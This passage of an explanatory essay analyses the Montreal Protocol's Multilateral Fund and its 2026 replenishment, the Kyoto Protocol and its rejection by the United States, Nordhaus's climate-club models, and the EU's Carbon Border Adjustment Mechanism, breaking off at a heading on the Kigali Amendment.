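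Companies could still exaggerate their costs, and some would have converted without a grant in order to keep foreign customers. The ceilings, the deduction for foreign ownership and the donors' half of the votes limited this waste but did not remove it.

A more serious complaint is that the Fund and the grace period rewarded expansion. A country whose limit depended on its CFC use in 1995–1997 had a reason to use more in those years, and a company expecting a grant had a reason to install equipment that it could later convert. The Executive Committee addressed the incentive for companies by refusing to pay for CFC capacity installed after 25 July 1995, but this did not remove a country's incentive to raise its baseline.

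The Fund also paid some factories to switch from CFCs to HCFCs, and later paid to move them off HCFCs. HCFCs were often the only affordable choice in the early 1990s, so although paying twice looks wasteful in hindsight, waiting for something better would have meant years of extra CFC emissions.

The problem of generous baselines has returned with HFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency finds that 69 of 84 approved national plans set 2029 targets above the country's average consumption. A country could meet such a target without cutting consumption, which makes it less clear that the grant paid for a reduction.

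Other critics think the Fund has outlived its purpose. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Latest rescissions bill finally kills spending on 1987 Montreal Protocol* argues that the treaty has met its original goals, since CFC use has almost ended, yet the United Nations still spends heavily on it. This is right about CFCs, but developing countries still have to end most HCFC use by 2030, and they agreed to do so on the understanding that the Fund would help. NRDC makes the same point and adds that the United States would break its commitments if it stopped paying.

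### The 2026 replenishment

The parties decide every three years how much to put into the Fund. At the Kigali meeting, after talks that ran past midnight, they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for 2024–2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) breaks down the earlier sum.

| | 2024–2026 ($ million) | 2027–2029 ($ million) |
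|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 |
| Carried over | 428.7 | 335 |
| Interest | 10.7 | – |
| Total | 965 | 695 |
| Estimated need | about 1,000 | 1,230–1,692 |

New contributions fell by almost a third. In 2023, governments provided nearly everything the technical panel thought necessary, but the new total covers 41–57% of the panel's estimate. That estimate, which allAfrica reported during the talks, is slightly lower than the panel's first one of $1,282–1,755 million, published in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). allAfrica also reported that the panel expects needs of $1.1–1.3 billion in 2030–2032 and $600–700 million in the following three years.

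Donors had questioned the panel's method at the July working-group meeting in Bangkok. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption rather than the maximum the treaty allows. If a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes, a limit of 90 and actual use of 70, the panel's method counts the cost of a 10-tonne cut even though the country already complies. Several parties opposed using recent consumption for the lower estimate. Their objection is reasonable if demand is growing quickly, since a country using 70 tonnes today may need help to stay under 90.

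The United States was among the strongest critics. Its delegates said the panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". They agreed with Australia that the previous replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and with New Zealand that overestimates led to large rollovers. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the replenishment to match the panel's estimate. Small countries worried that training and administration cost them nearly as much as they cost larger countries, however little refrigerant they used.

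The unspent money supports the donors' position to some extent. In 2023, the parties asked the Executive Committee to commit the whole $965 million by the end of 2026. If the $335 million carried over all came from that budget, the Fund used about $630 million in three years, slightly less than it will have for the next three. But slow spending may reflect slow approval of projects rather than a lack of need. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the underspending a missed opportunity, and KT Press reports that the agency wanted another replenishment close to $965 million. Countries also have less time left, because the HCFC deadline falls the day after the new period ends.

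The Fund had lost political support in the United States before these talks. In 2025, President Trump proposed cancelling money for the Montreal Protocol as part of a $437 million cut to international programmes (Society of Environmental Journalists' *5 Things To Know About Trump's Attacks On The Montreal Protocol*). Congress passed the wider $9 billion package, which took back tens of millions of dollars related to the treaty (E&E News' *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*). House Republicans then proposed no funding for 2026 (E&E News' *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*).

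The United States objects to China's status as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, partly because the two countries compete. That status makes China eligible for grants and gives it later deadlines. China was poor and used few CFCs when the United States agreed to help it in 1990, but it has since become the world's largest maker of CFC replacements. In 2023, the United States asked to have China reclassified as developed. China called for the item to be removed from the agenda, and delegates set it aside for informal talks. Side payments to a poor country can become hard to defend if it later becomes a rival, even if they looked cheap at first.

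Few people expect the United States to leave the treaty. Withdrawal could hurt American businesses, according to E&E News, and the White House's 2026 budget request kept the money for applying the treaty's rules at home. But a country can stop contributing and remain a member, and the trade ban does nothing to make it pay. In 2023, Russia and four other former Soviet states said that payments to the Fund were voluntary, and the other parties agreed to delete a paragraph about such countries' unpaid contributions. If the United States again owed 22% of new contributions and paid none of it, the Fund would lose about $79 million of its $360 million.

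## The Kyoto Protocol and its rejection by the United States

American officials worried in 1990 that the ozone fund would set an expensive precedent for the climate talks. By the time governments met in Kyoto in December 1997, the United States objected mainly that developing countries would face no limits.

The protocol limited emissions only for the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the 1992 climate convention. Together they had to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, according to Eurofound's *ETUC anticipates green job creation under Kyoto Protocol*. Each country had its own target.

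| Party | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide in 1990 | Target (change from 1990) | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.0% | −7% | +16.3% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.1% | −8% | −1.5% |
| Russia | 17.5% | 0 | −28.7% |
| Japan | 8.5% | −6% | +6.9% |
| Canada | 3.4% | −6% | +25.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% | +8% | +25.6% |

The shares come from Barrett's *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998). The 2005 figures, which exclude forests and land use, come from his 2008 article arguing against the treaty's design.

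A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to a country that exceeded its limit. Russia had a large surplus to sell because its industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union. Critics called such surpluses "hot air". The projections Barrett used put Russia's emissions in 2000 at 406 million tonnes of carbon dioxide below its limit. If the targets had applied that year, the United States could have met about three-quarters of its required cut by buying this surplus, without any country reducing emissions.

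### The Senate's two conditions

On 25 July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. In the text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators urged the president not to sign a climate agreement that did either of two things:

- limited the emissions of industrialised countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period
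- seriously harmed the American economy

The resolution was not binding, but the United States can ratify a treaty only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

Much of the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), was about jobs. Hagel cited an estimate by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, that a treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Wendell Ford of Kentucky put the loss as high as 600,000 a year, while an article Hagel added to the record predicted 250,000 in total. These were rough guesses, since governments had not yet agreed on targets and the Clinton administration had just given up on producing its own economic forecast.

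Hagel also quoted a draft study for the Energy Department on the oil refining, chemicals, paper, steel, aluminium and cement industries. According to the draft, limits would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. Byrd found this worrying but pointed out that it was a worst case.

Unions and employers made nearly the same argument. In February 1997, the AFL-CIO warned that exempting developing countries would encourage companies "to export jobs, capital, and pollution" (Brecher, *The Ambiguous History of Labor and Global Warming*, 2007). The president of the National Association of Manufacturers told Congress that investment would leave for developing countries. After Kyoto, the chair of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that claimed to represent more than 230,000 companies, called the treaty "fatally flawed" (Global Climate Coalition, *Climate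 Watch*, 1998).

Economists expected less leakage than this suggests. One study that Barrett cites estimated that for every 100 tons the industrialised countries cut, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 10 tons. At that rate, Kyoto would have kept at least 90% of its effect on the climate, but the lost business would have fallen on a few industries with the means to lobby against it.

Some members of Congress were more concerned about China as a rival. At a House hearing the day before the Senate vote, Dana Rohrabacher pointed to a $40 billion trade deficit with China and objected to giving a "major competitor" any further advantage. The committee's chairman, Benjamin Gilman, cited Chinese missile and nuclear transfers as reasons to doubt that China would keep a promise on climate (House Committee on International Relations, *Global Climate Negotiations*, 1998). A remedy for leakage would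 not have fully addressed either man's objection.

The senators voted unanimously despite large disagreements. Hagel doubted the science and rejected emissions trading in any form. Byrd wanted a treaty and believed people were probably changing the climate. He said developing countries could start with modest limits suited to their level of development. John Kerry of Massachusetts voted for the resolution after concluding that a poor country could take five or more extra years to meet its goals.

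As Kerry read the first condition, the Montreal Protocol would probably have met it, because it gave developing countries definite limits after a ten-year delay. Kyoto failed the condition on any reading, because it set no limits for developing countries at any date. Governments had agreed to this exemption in Berlin in 1995. An early draft of Kyoto would have let developing countries volunteer for limits, but negotiators removed the clause, apparently because China and India insisted.

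### From signature to rejection

According to the National Environmental Trust's *Kyoto Press & Field Briefing #11* (1997), Byrd praised the American negotiators for securing emissions trading and refused to join threats to kill the treaty in the Senate. The State Department's *The Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (1998) described the agreement as a "down payment" on the participation of developing countries.

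The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998. In *Statement by Vice President Gore on the United States' Signing*, Gore (1998) explained that the signature imposed no obligations. He added that the administration would not submit the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries, and President Clinton never submitted it.

President George W. Bush ended the uncertainty on 13 March 2001, when he stated his opposition to Kyoto in a letter to Hagel and three other senators. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001) gives two reasons, which closely match the Senate's conditions. Bush wrote that the treaty exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The 80% figure is roughly right for population but not for emissions. Ford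 had told the Senate in 1997 that developed and developing countries emitted about the same amount of carbon.

Bush also cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective, although senators had voted before the treaty existed and some of them wanted a treaty. In the same letter, he rejected mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power plants because coal supplied more than half of American electricity, California was short of power, and no company was selling technology to capture and store the gas. In effect, he was saying that the United States had no substitute ready. edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol* reports that he repeated his opposition to Kyoto two weeks later at a press conference with the German chancellor.

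The United States probably had reasons to reject Kyoto beyond the fear of losing jobs to China. Cost-benefit estimates at the time put the protocol's costs to the country above its benefits, even if American firms lost no customers to foreign competitors.

### Easier terms for Japan and Canada

The American exit gave the remaining countries more bargaining power. Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries with 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The industrialised countries other than the United States had only 64%, so the treaty would fail if countries with more than about 9% also stayed out. Russia could block it alone, and so could Japan and Canada together, with almost 12%.

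Barrett writes that Japan and Canada, worried about leakage, demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests. Under the rules that governments agreed later in 2001, Japan could count up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year from forest management, and Canada 12 million. Each country had promised to cut emissions by only 6%, and the maximum credit equaled nearly 4% of Japan's 1990 emissions and about 7% of Canada's. Russia did not ratify until 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Kyoto took effect in February 2005.

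The forest credits did not put Canada on track to meet its Kyoto target. By 2005, its emissions were 31 percentage points above the target, or 60 points when forests and land use were included. Canada also sold most of its exports to the United States, where its competitors faced no Kyoto limit.

In December 2011, Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. He estimated that staying would require Canada to spend about C$14 billion on foreign emissions credits, and said Kyoto could not work without the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended. Barrett had asked in 1998 what would stop a member from leaving once the costs became too steep. The treaty required only a year's notice, and Canada paid no penalty.

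### Barrett's three tests

Barrett argues that a treaty can do much for the climate only if it requires deep cuts while attracting nearly all the important countries and making them comply. In his view, Kyoto failed on all three counts.

The United States lost nothing by staying out of the Kyoto Protocol. China and India joined because the treaty required no cuts from them, and Russia joined with surplus emission allowances to sell. The treaty could take effect only once its members included countries responsible for 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This rule gave a country a reason to ratify only if its decision would bring the treaty into force. After that, an additional member did not change the other members' obligations.

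A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. If it emitted 100 tonnes too much, it had to make 130 tonnes of extra cuts. But its next limit needed its consent, so it could demand one 130 tonnes looser and lose nothing. The other members could ban it from trading emission permits, but that would hurt some of them too. Banning a large seller, for instance, would raise the price for every buyer.

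Barrett contrasts this with a 2003 trade dispute in which the European Union could punish the United States without hurting anyone who had obeyed the rules. The United States had kept its tariffs on imported steel after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, whose rules then allowed the EU to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect.

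Kyoto's members complied better than Barrett expected. All 36 countries that remained bound by their targets met them, though nine had to use foreign credits. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks, because the Soviet collapse and the 2008 financial crisis had lowered emissions in many of these countries, and Canada had already withdrawn.

Kyoto did worst on the depth of its cuts. Even if every country had joined and complied perfectly, world emissions would still have risen. Barrett also doubts that negotiators could simply have set tougher targets, since more countries would then have stayed out or missed them. The forest credits reflected this trade-off, since they kept Japan and Canada in the treaty by reducing what it achieved.

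### Kyoto as a first step

Kyoto's defenders expected later agreements to tighten the limits and bring in developing countries, while a rising price on emissions encouraged companies to develop cleaner technology. They never claimed that a 5% cut would stabilise the climate. Barrett himself wrote in 1998 that Kyoto was "really just a beginning". Montreal had also started with cuts too small to solve the problem.

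The Kyoto Protocol gave the European Union a reason to set up its emissions trading system in 2005, and the system has outlasted the treaty. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level. The EU might have acted anyway, but a binding target made the system easier to justify.

But the plan depended on a second step, and Kyoto gave countries little reason to take it. Kyoto's limits lasted five years, while Montreal's were permanent. A coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years, but a company deciding what to build in 2005 did not know whether it would face any limit after 2012. A government that cut more than it had to might also have invited a tougher target in the next round. Under Montreal, developing countries already knew they would have to reach the same end point as everyone else.

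By 1998, 11 years after it was signed, the Montreal Protocol had gone through seven adjustments and amendments. Kyoto's first targets took effect only in its eleventh year. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then refused new targets for 2013–2020, and the amendment setting those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### The four levers for carbon dioxide

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, whereas carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles and thousands of power stations and factories. Fewer companies extract the fuel, and the research group InfluenceMap traced half of the world's fossil-fuel and cement emissions in 2023 to 36 companies. Emissions are even more concentrated by government, with China, the United States, India and the European Union accounting for about 60%.

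A small group could therefore negotiate most of a climate agreement. The harder problem is finding something else for the producers to sell. CFC makers could hope to sell their customers a replacement, but a coal company has no particular advantage in selling solar panels. Many of the 36 companies are also owned by states that depend on their revenue.

In 1997, the lack of substitutes for fossil fuels was probably the largest difference between carbon dioxide and CFCs. The rounded figures below show how much has changed since then.

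| | 1997 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, per watt | $4 | $0.10–0.30 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, per kilowatt-hour of storage | Well over $1,000 | $108 |
| Wind and solar share of world electricity | 0.1% | 15% |
| Electric share of new cars | Almost none | About a quarter |
| Fossil share of all energy | About 80% | About 80% |

Kyoto had no trade ban like Montreal's. It also counted emissions where they occurred, so a country could meet its target by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Montreal had closed that loophole for CFCs by limiting consumption.

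A trade ban would have been hard to design, because steel made with coal looks the same as steel made with clean electricity. The same problem led the ozone negotiators to give up on covering circuit boards, but for carbon dioxide it applies to almost everything a factory makes. Trade pressure would also have missed most emissions, since only about a quarter of carbon dioxide emissions come from making goods for export. The rest come mainly from electricity production, transport, heating and making goods for domestic use.

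Climate payments to developing countries would also have to be far larger. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the ozone fund by July 2007, according to Barrett. In 2024, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, and many recipients had asked for over $1 trillion. The ozone fund's largest budget was about $320 million a year, so the climate goal is more than 900 times as large. The two are not fully comparable, because climate finance includes loans and money for adapting to warming. Still, a rich country can hardly see a bill this size as a cheap way to bring the rest of the world into an agreement.

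Under Kyoto, industrialised countries could earn credits by funding emission cuts in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism. This could be very wasteful. Barrett cites an estimate that eliminating one group of industrial gases would have cost less than €100 million, while the credits for doing so cost about €4.7 billion. Developing countries also had no emission limits, so it was hard to show that a project had cut emissions and would not have gone ahead anyway.

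### Does cheap clean energy supply the missing lever?

Many energy analysts now argue that the fear of losing business is outdated. In 2024, electricity from new solar farms cost a worldwide average of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its 2010 cost and usually less than electricity from new fossil-fuel plants. If the clean option is cheaper, a country that adopts it first gains an advantage over its rivals. China's emissions were roughly flat from early 2024 through 2025, largely because new solar and wind power met most of the growth in its electricity demand.

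The argument is strong for new power plants and much weaker for existing ones. Suppose electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour from a new solar farm and 7 cents from a new coal plant, but an existing coal plant needs only 3 cents of fuel. A company that needs more power will build the solar farm without any treaty. A company that owns the old plant will keep burning coal unless a government stops it. This helps explain how solar power grew so quickly while world emissions kept rising. Solar farms also need storage or backup at night, and clean steel, cement and aviation fuel still generally cost more than conventional versions.

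Cheap solar power also reduces the payments that poor countries need, but doesn't eliminate them, because almost all of a solar farm's cost is upfront and companies in poor countries often pay high interest rates to borrow.

Substitutes for fossil fuels have also heightened concerns about relative gains. China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, about three-quarters of its batteries and roughly 70% of its electric cars. European producers feared in 1986 that a CFC treaty would cost them customers to DuPont, and American politicians now have a similar fear that climate limits would benefit Chinese manufacturers. In 2024, the United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. Cheap substitutes lower the cost of an agreement, but they may not persuade a government to join if its main rival sells them.

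### The Paris Agreement and the second American exit

Kyoto set emissions targets for only some countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires every member, including China and India, to submit a climate plan and update it every five years, but each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. By Barrett's tests, Paris gained participation by largely giving up on enforcing compliance. President Obama could join without a Senate vote, partly because the targets were not legally binding.

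This did not end the American complaint. In 2017, President Trump said that Paris disadvantaged the United States to the benefit of other countries, though the agreement let his government choose an easier target. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined under President Biden in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so in late 2026 the United States was outside Paris but still a party to the convention.

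## Carbon border charges and climate clubs

A country that stayed out of Kyoto or Paris lost no trade by doing so. Two proposals would change that. A border carbon charge makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases emitted in making their goods. A climate club is a group of states that cut emissions together and put tariffs on imports from states outside the group. The European Union began applying a border charge in January 2026. Nobody has yet tried a club with tariffs, and the Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has no penalties.

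### Equalising costs or forcing countries to join

A complete border charge, as Barrett describes it, makes importers pay the domestic carbon price on the emissions from making their goods, and refunds that price to exporters on what they sell abroad. Domestic companies then lose no customers to foreign rivals because of the carbon price. This deals with leakage and the competitiveness concern, but countries can still free ride. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives the example of American coal-fired power stations. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a foreign charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect those power stations.

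Nordhaus proposes that members of a climate club put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from a non-member. He reasons that all of a non-member's emissions harm other countries, not only the emissions from making its exports.

Suppose a country sells club members $100 billion of goods a year, and producing them emits 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of sales. A border charge of $50 a tonne would total $1.5 billion, and a 5% tariff $5 billion. The country could reduce the border charge by cutting emissions at its export factories alone, but to escape the tariff it would have to join the club and limit emissions throughout its economy.

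### Why clubs without penalties stay small

Nordhaus starts with what countries would do on their own. If climate damage is proportional to the size of an economy, a country's best carbon price is

τ = θ × γ

where γ is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide and θ is the country's share of world output. A country with a tenth of the world economy would charge a tenth of what its emissions really cost. Given the actual sizes of countries, the world average comes to about 12% of the efficient price.

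Countries can do better by forming a club in which each member sets its carbon price to reflect the damage its emissions do to all members. But the price rises with each new member, and so does the temptation to leave. Suppose there are ten identical countries, a tonne of carbon dioxide does $10 of damage in each, and every extra $1 on the carbon price makes a country cut another million tonnes a year. If a member leaves, the others lower their price because they no longer count the damage to that country.

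| Members | Carbon price in the club ($ a tonne) | Gain for a member that stays ($ million a year) | Gain if it leaves ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 30 | 450 | 450 |
| 4 | 40 | 800 | 950 |
| 10 | 100 | 5,000 | 8,150 |

In a club of ten, a member avoids $10 billion of damage and spends $5 billion on its own cuts. If it leaves, the other nine still cut a total of 810 million tonnes and it makes only 10 million tonnes of cheap cuts, so it is more than $3 billion better off. Only clubs of two or three are stable, as Nordhaus also finds for identical countries. If the ten countries form five pairs, the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level.

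### Nordhaus's simulations

To test whether tariffs would help, Nordhaus divided the world of 2011 into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. A region that joins the club must keep its carbon price at or above an agreed target. It joins if this raises its national income after accounting for climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effect of tariffs. For each combination of four target prices and 11 tariff rates from 0% to 10%, Nordhaus looked for a club that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

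The table shows his example of the American decision when the target price is $25 a ton and the other rich countries have joined.

| $ billion a year | No tariff: US joins | No tariff: US stays out | 4% tariff: US joins | 4% tariff: US stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | +36.7 | −15.6 |
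| Total | −1.2 | +7.0 | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club, but with a 4% tariff it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. About 70% of this change comes from taxing the goods of countries still outside, since a large buyer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. The rest comes from avoiding the tariff on its own exports. The gain from taxing outsiders would shrink as more countries joined.

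| Target carbon price ($ a ton) | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| 25 | 1% | 9 |
| 25 | 3% | 15 |
| 50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable club |
| 50 | 6% | 13 |
| 100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable club |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins the climate club without a tariff. When he started the club with Kyoto's industrialised members and no penalties, it always collapsed.

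Tariffs are much less effective when the target carbon price is high. In the model, emission cuts rise roughly in line with the carbon price, from 18% at $25 to 72% at $100, so the total cost of the cuts rises about sixteenfold, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. At $100, most regions would rather face the tariff than join, and because few join, few levy it. At medium tariff rates, a $100 target produces a lower global average carbon price than a $50 target.

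### If outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that governments would first amend world trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid retaliation. This is a large assumption, because the countries facing the tariffs would have a say in changing the law. He also warned that the dangers to the trading system might outweigh the benefits.

In a 2021 study, Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider dropped the assumption that countries outside the club won't retaliate. Their summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, reports that tariffs then attract new members only if the club is already large enough. In a smaller club, tariffs can reduce cooperation. Retaliation therefore creates a participation threshold like the one in the ozone treaty. Even when the club grows, the disruption to trade can cause substantial losses. Hagen and Schneider find that a club needs both Europe and the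 United States to succeed, which makes a successful club unlikely while the United States is outside the Paris Agreement.

*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany 2025) reaches a more mixed result. Its model includes fossil fuel markets and limits how much a country can lose from being cut off from trade. If outsiders do not retaliate, the best club has a carbon tax of $110 a ton and a 50% tariff, far above the tariffs Nordhaus considered. Every country joins except a few fossil fuel producers, such as Russia and Saudi Arabia.

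When outsiders impose tariffs a tenth as high as the club's, the best carbon tax falls below $100. But when they match the club's tariffs, the club can get every country to join by threatening a 100% tariff, because outsiders would lose so much in a trade war. Bourany assumes that a single planner sets the club's policy, so the model doesn't show whether real governments would carry out such a threat.

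Border charges do much worse in these models than club tariffs. To replace the 50% tariff, Bourany's club would have to charge imports $1,250 a ton, more than ten times its own carbon tax. If trade rules required the border charge to equal the carbon tax, the club's best price would be $45 a ton, and it would have fewer members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4% of what globally optimal carbon pricing could.

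These are good reasons to doubt that a border charge will produce a worldwide agreement. They matter less for its other purpose, letting a government raise its carbon price without losing industry to countries that have none.

### The European Union's charge

The European charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes it as a tool to prevent carbon leakage and promote decarbonisation worldwide.

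European factories need a permit for each tonne they emit, but the EU has given heavy industry most of its permits free to protect it from foreign competition. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the EU created the border charge to replace these free permits. Under the 2023 schedule, the free allowance falls to 97.5% of its full level in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and zero in 2034. The EU reduces the charge on imports by the same allowance.

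Suppose a permit costs €80 and the full allowance for a tonne of steel is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2026, the allowance is 97.5% of that, or 1.365 tonnes. If making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the importer owes about €51 for the remaining 0.635 tonnes.

| Year | Allowance left (tonnes) | Charge on steel that emitted 2 tonnes (€) | Charge on steel that emitted 1.4 tonnes (€) |
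|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.365 | 51 | 3 |
| 2030 | 0.721 | 102 | 54 |
| 2034 | 0 | 160 | 112 |

A European mill with the same emissions would pay the same amount for permits, so the charge counts as equalising. If steel sells for €650 a tonne, the charge on dirtier steel rises from about 8% of its price to 25%. The EU's version doesn't give exporters a refund, so it protects European companies at home but not in foreign markets.

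Importers won't pay the carbon charge on their 2026 imports until 2027. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers combined are exempt, according to SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027*. The EU has not exempted the poorest countries.

On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of iron, steel or aluminium to the EU's carbon border levy from 2028. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market.

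India and China object that the charge is protectionist and shifts the cost of climate policy onto developing countries, even though rich countries caused most past emissions. They also argue that under the 1992 climate convention, rich countries are supposed to do more. The United States objects mainly to the cost and paperwork for exporters. In a 2025 trade deal with the United States, the European Commission promised to look for more flexibility in applying the charge.

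### Have other governments adopted carbon prices?

The European charge gives other governments a financial reason to price carbon themselves. In the example, the importer of the dirtier steel owes the EU €160 a tonne in 2034. If the exporting country already charged €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, it would collect that €160 instead, and its steelmakers would be no worse off when selling to Europe.

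The EU has made its deduction for carbon costs paid abroad harder to exploit. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that importers may deduct only what the producer actually paid, after free permits and refunds. The foreign scheme must also cover goods sold domestically, not just exports. Otherwise, a government could charge for carbon only on shipments to Europe and exempt the rest of its industry.

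Turkey is probably the clearest case of a government responding. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and adopted emissions trading rules in August 2026, which the law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer presents in *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) as part of Turkey's response to EU policy. Turkey sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, so it had a lot to lose.

The EU also recognises schemes in China, India, South Korea and Britain, but these are weaker evidence of its influence. South Korea's scheme dates from 2015, and Britain's replaced its membership of the EU's own system after Brexit. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, which fits the European timetable, but it had planned a wider market for years. It also gives companies most of their permits free, so they would have little to deduct from the border charge. The charge has probably sped up carbon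 pricing in some countries that trade heavily with Europe, though not necessarily at prices high enough to cut emissions much.

### Barrett's doubts about broad penalties

Barrett doubts that governments would carry out severe trade penalties, and he also questions whether other countries would accept them as legitimate. Someone has to decide how much each country should cut emissions and how heavily to punish it for refusing. If a group of powerful states uses a blunt tariff to enforce an agreement that others think unfair, it may start a trade war. He recalls that when Britain took climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry because they wanted the issue to stay in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote.

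The European charge is milder than the penalties Barrett had in mind. Importers pay only what European producers pay, and the charge doesn't depend on a judgment about how much other countries should cut. India and China still call it unfair, and they would have a stronger case against a tariff on all their exports. The money goes to European governments, whereas the ozone treaty combined its trade ban with a fund for developing countries.

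The EU has shown that a modest carbon border charge is credible by introducing one. European steelmakers want the charge because they are losing their free emissions permits, much as CFC producers wanted protection from unregulated rivals. This support makes the charge more credible, but it also makes it look like protectionism, which can make it seem less legitimate. The charge will be harder to maintain in the 2030s, when it is several times larger and European steel buyers have more reason to ask for exemptions.

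American supporters of carbon tariffs face the same difficulty. *Lessons for Climate Action* (Bertelsen, 2024) argues that the United States should copy the ozone treaty's trade penalties for goods such as steel and aluminium. It notes that American manufacturers emit less than most of their foreign competitors. It also proposes offering poorer countries finance and technical help, which partly answers Barrett's objection. But a standard that American factories already meet would cost them little, and foreign governments could reasonably suspect that it was meant to win customers for American firms. The United States and the EU began negotiating such an arrangement for steel and aluminium in 2021 but could not agree on one.

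### Why a ban on CFCs was easier to run

Under Article 4, a customs officer needed to know whether a refrigerator contained CFCs and whether it came from a non-party. The European charge requires a measurement for each factory, because identical products can have very different emissions. Importers must either get verified figures from the foreign factory, including emissions from some of its materials, or use standard values set by the EU. To deduct a carbon price paid abroad, they need an independent certificate of that price or must use a standard price published by the European Commission.

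Companies can then lower the charge without lowering emissions. Suppose a steelmaker has been exporting to Europe from a mill that emits 2 tonnes per tonne of steel, and has another mill that emits 1.4. It can send the cleaner steel to Europe instead and sell the rest at home. In 2034, this would save €48 a tonne in the example above, with both mills running as before. EU officials call this resource shuffling. In June 2026, EU governments proposed requiring importers of high-risk goods to prove it had not happened, according to Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments*. The ozone negotiators did not face this problem with CFCs, because every tonne of a given CFC does the same harm wherever a company makes it.

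It is also hard to limit which goods the charge covers. If the EU charges for steel but not for screws, a foreign company can avoid the charge by turning its steel into screws before shipping it. Adding screws to the list gives companies a reason to ship finished machines instead. Manufacturers used CFCs for only a few purposes, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol could cover most products containing them with a short list. By contrast, almost every manufactured product involves some carbon emissions.

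## The Kigali Amendment, a climate agreement built on the ozone treaty

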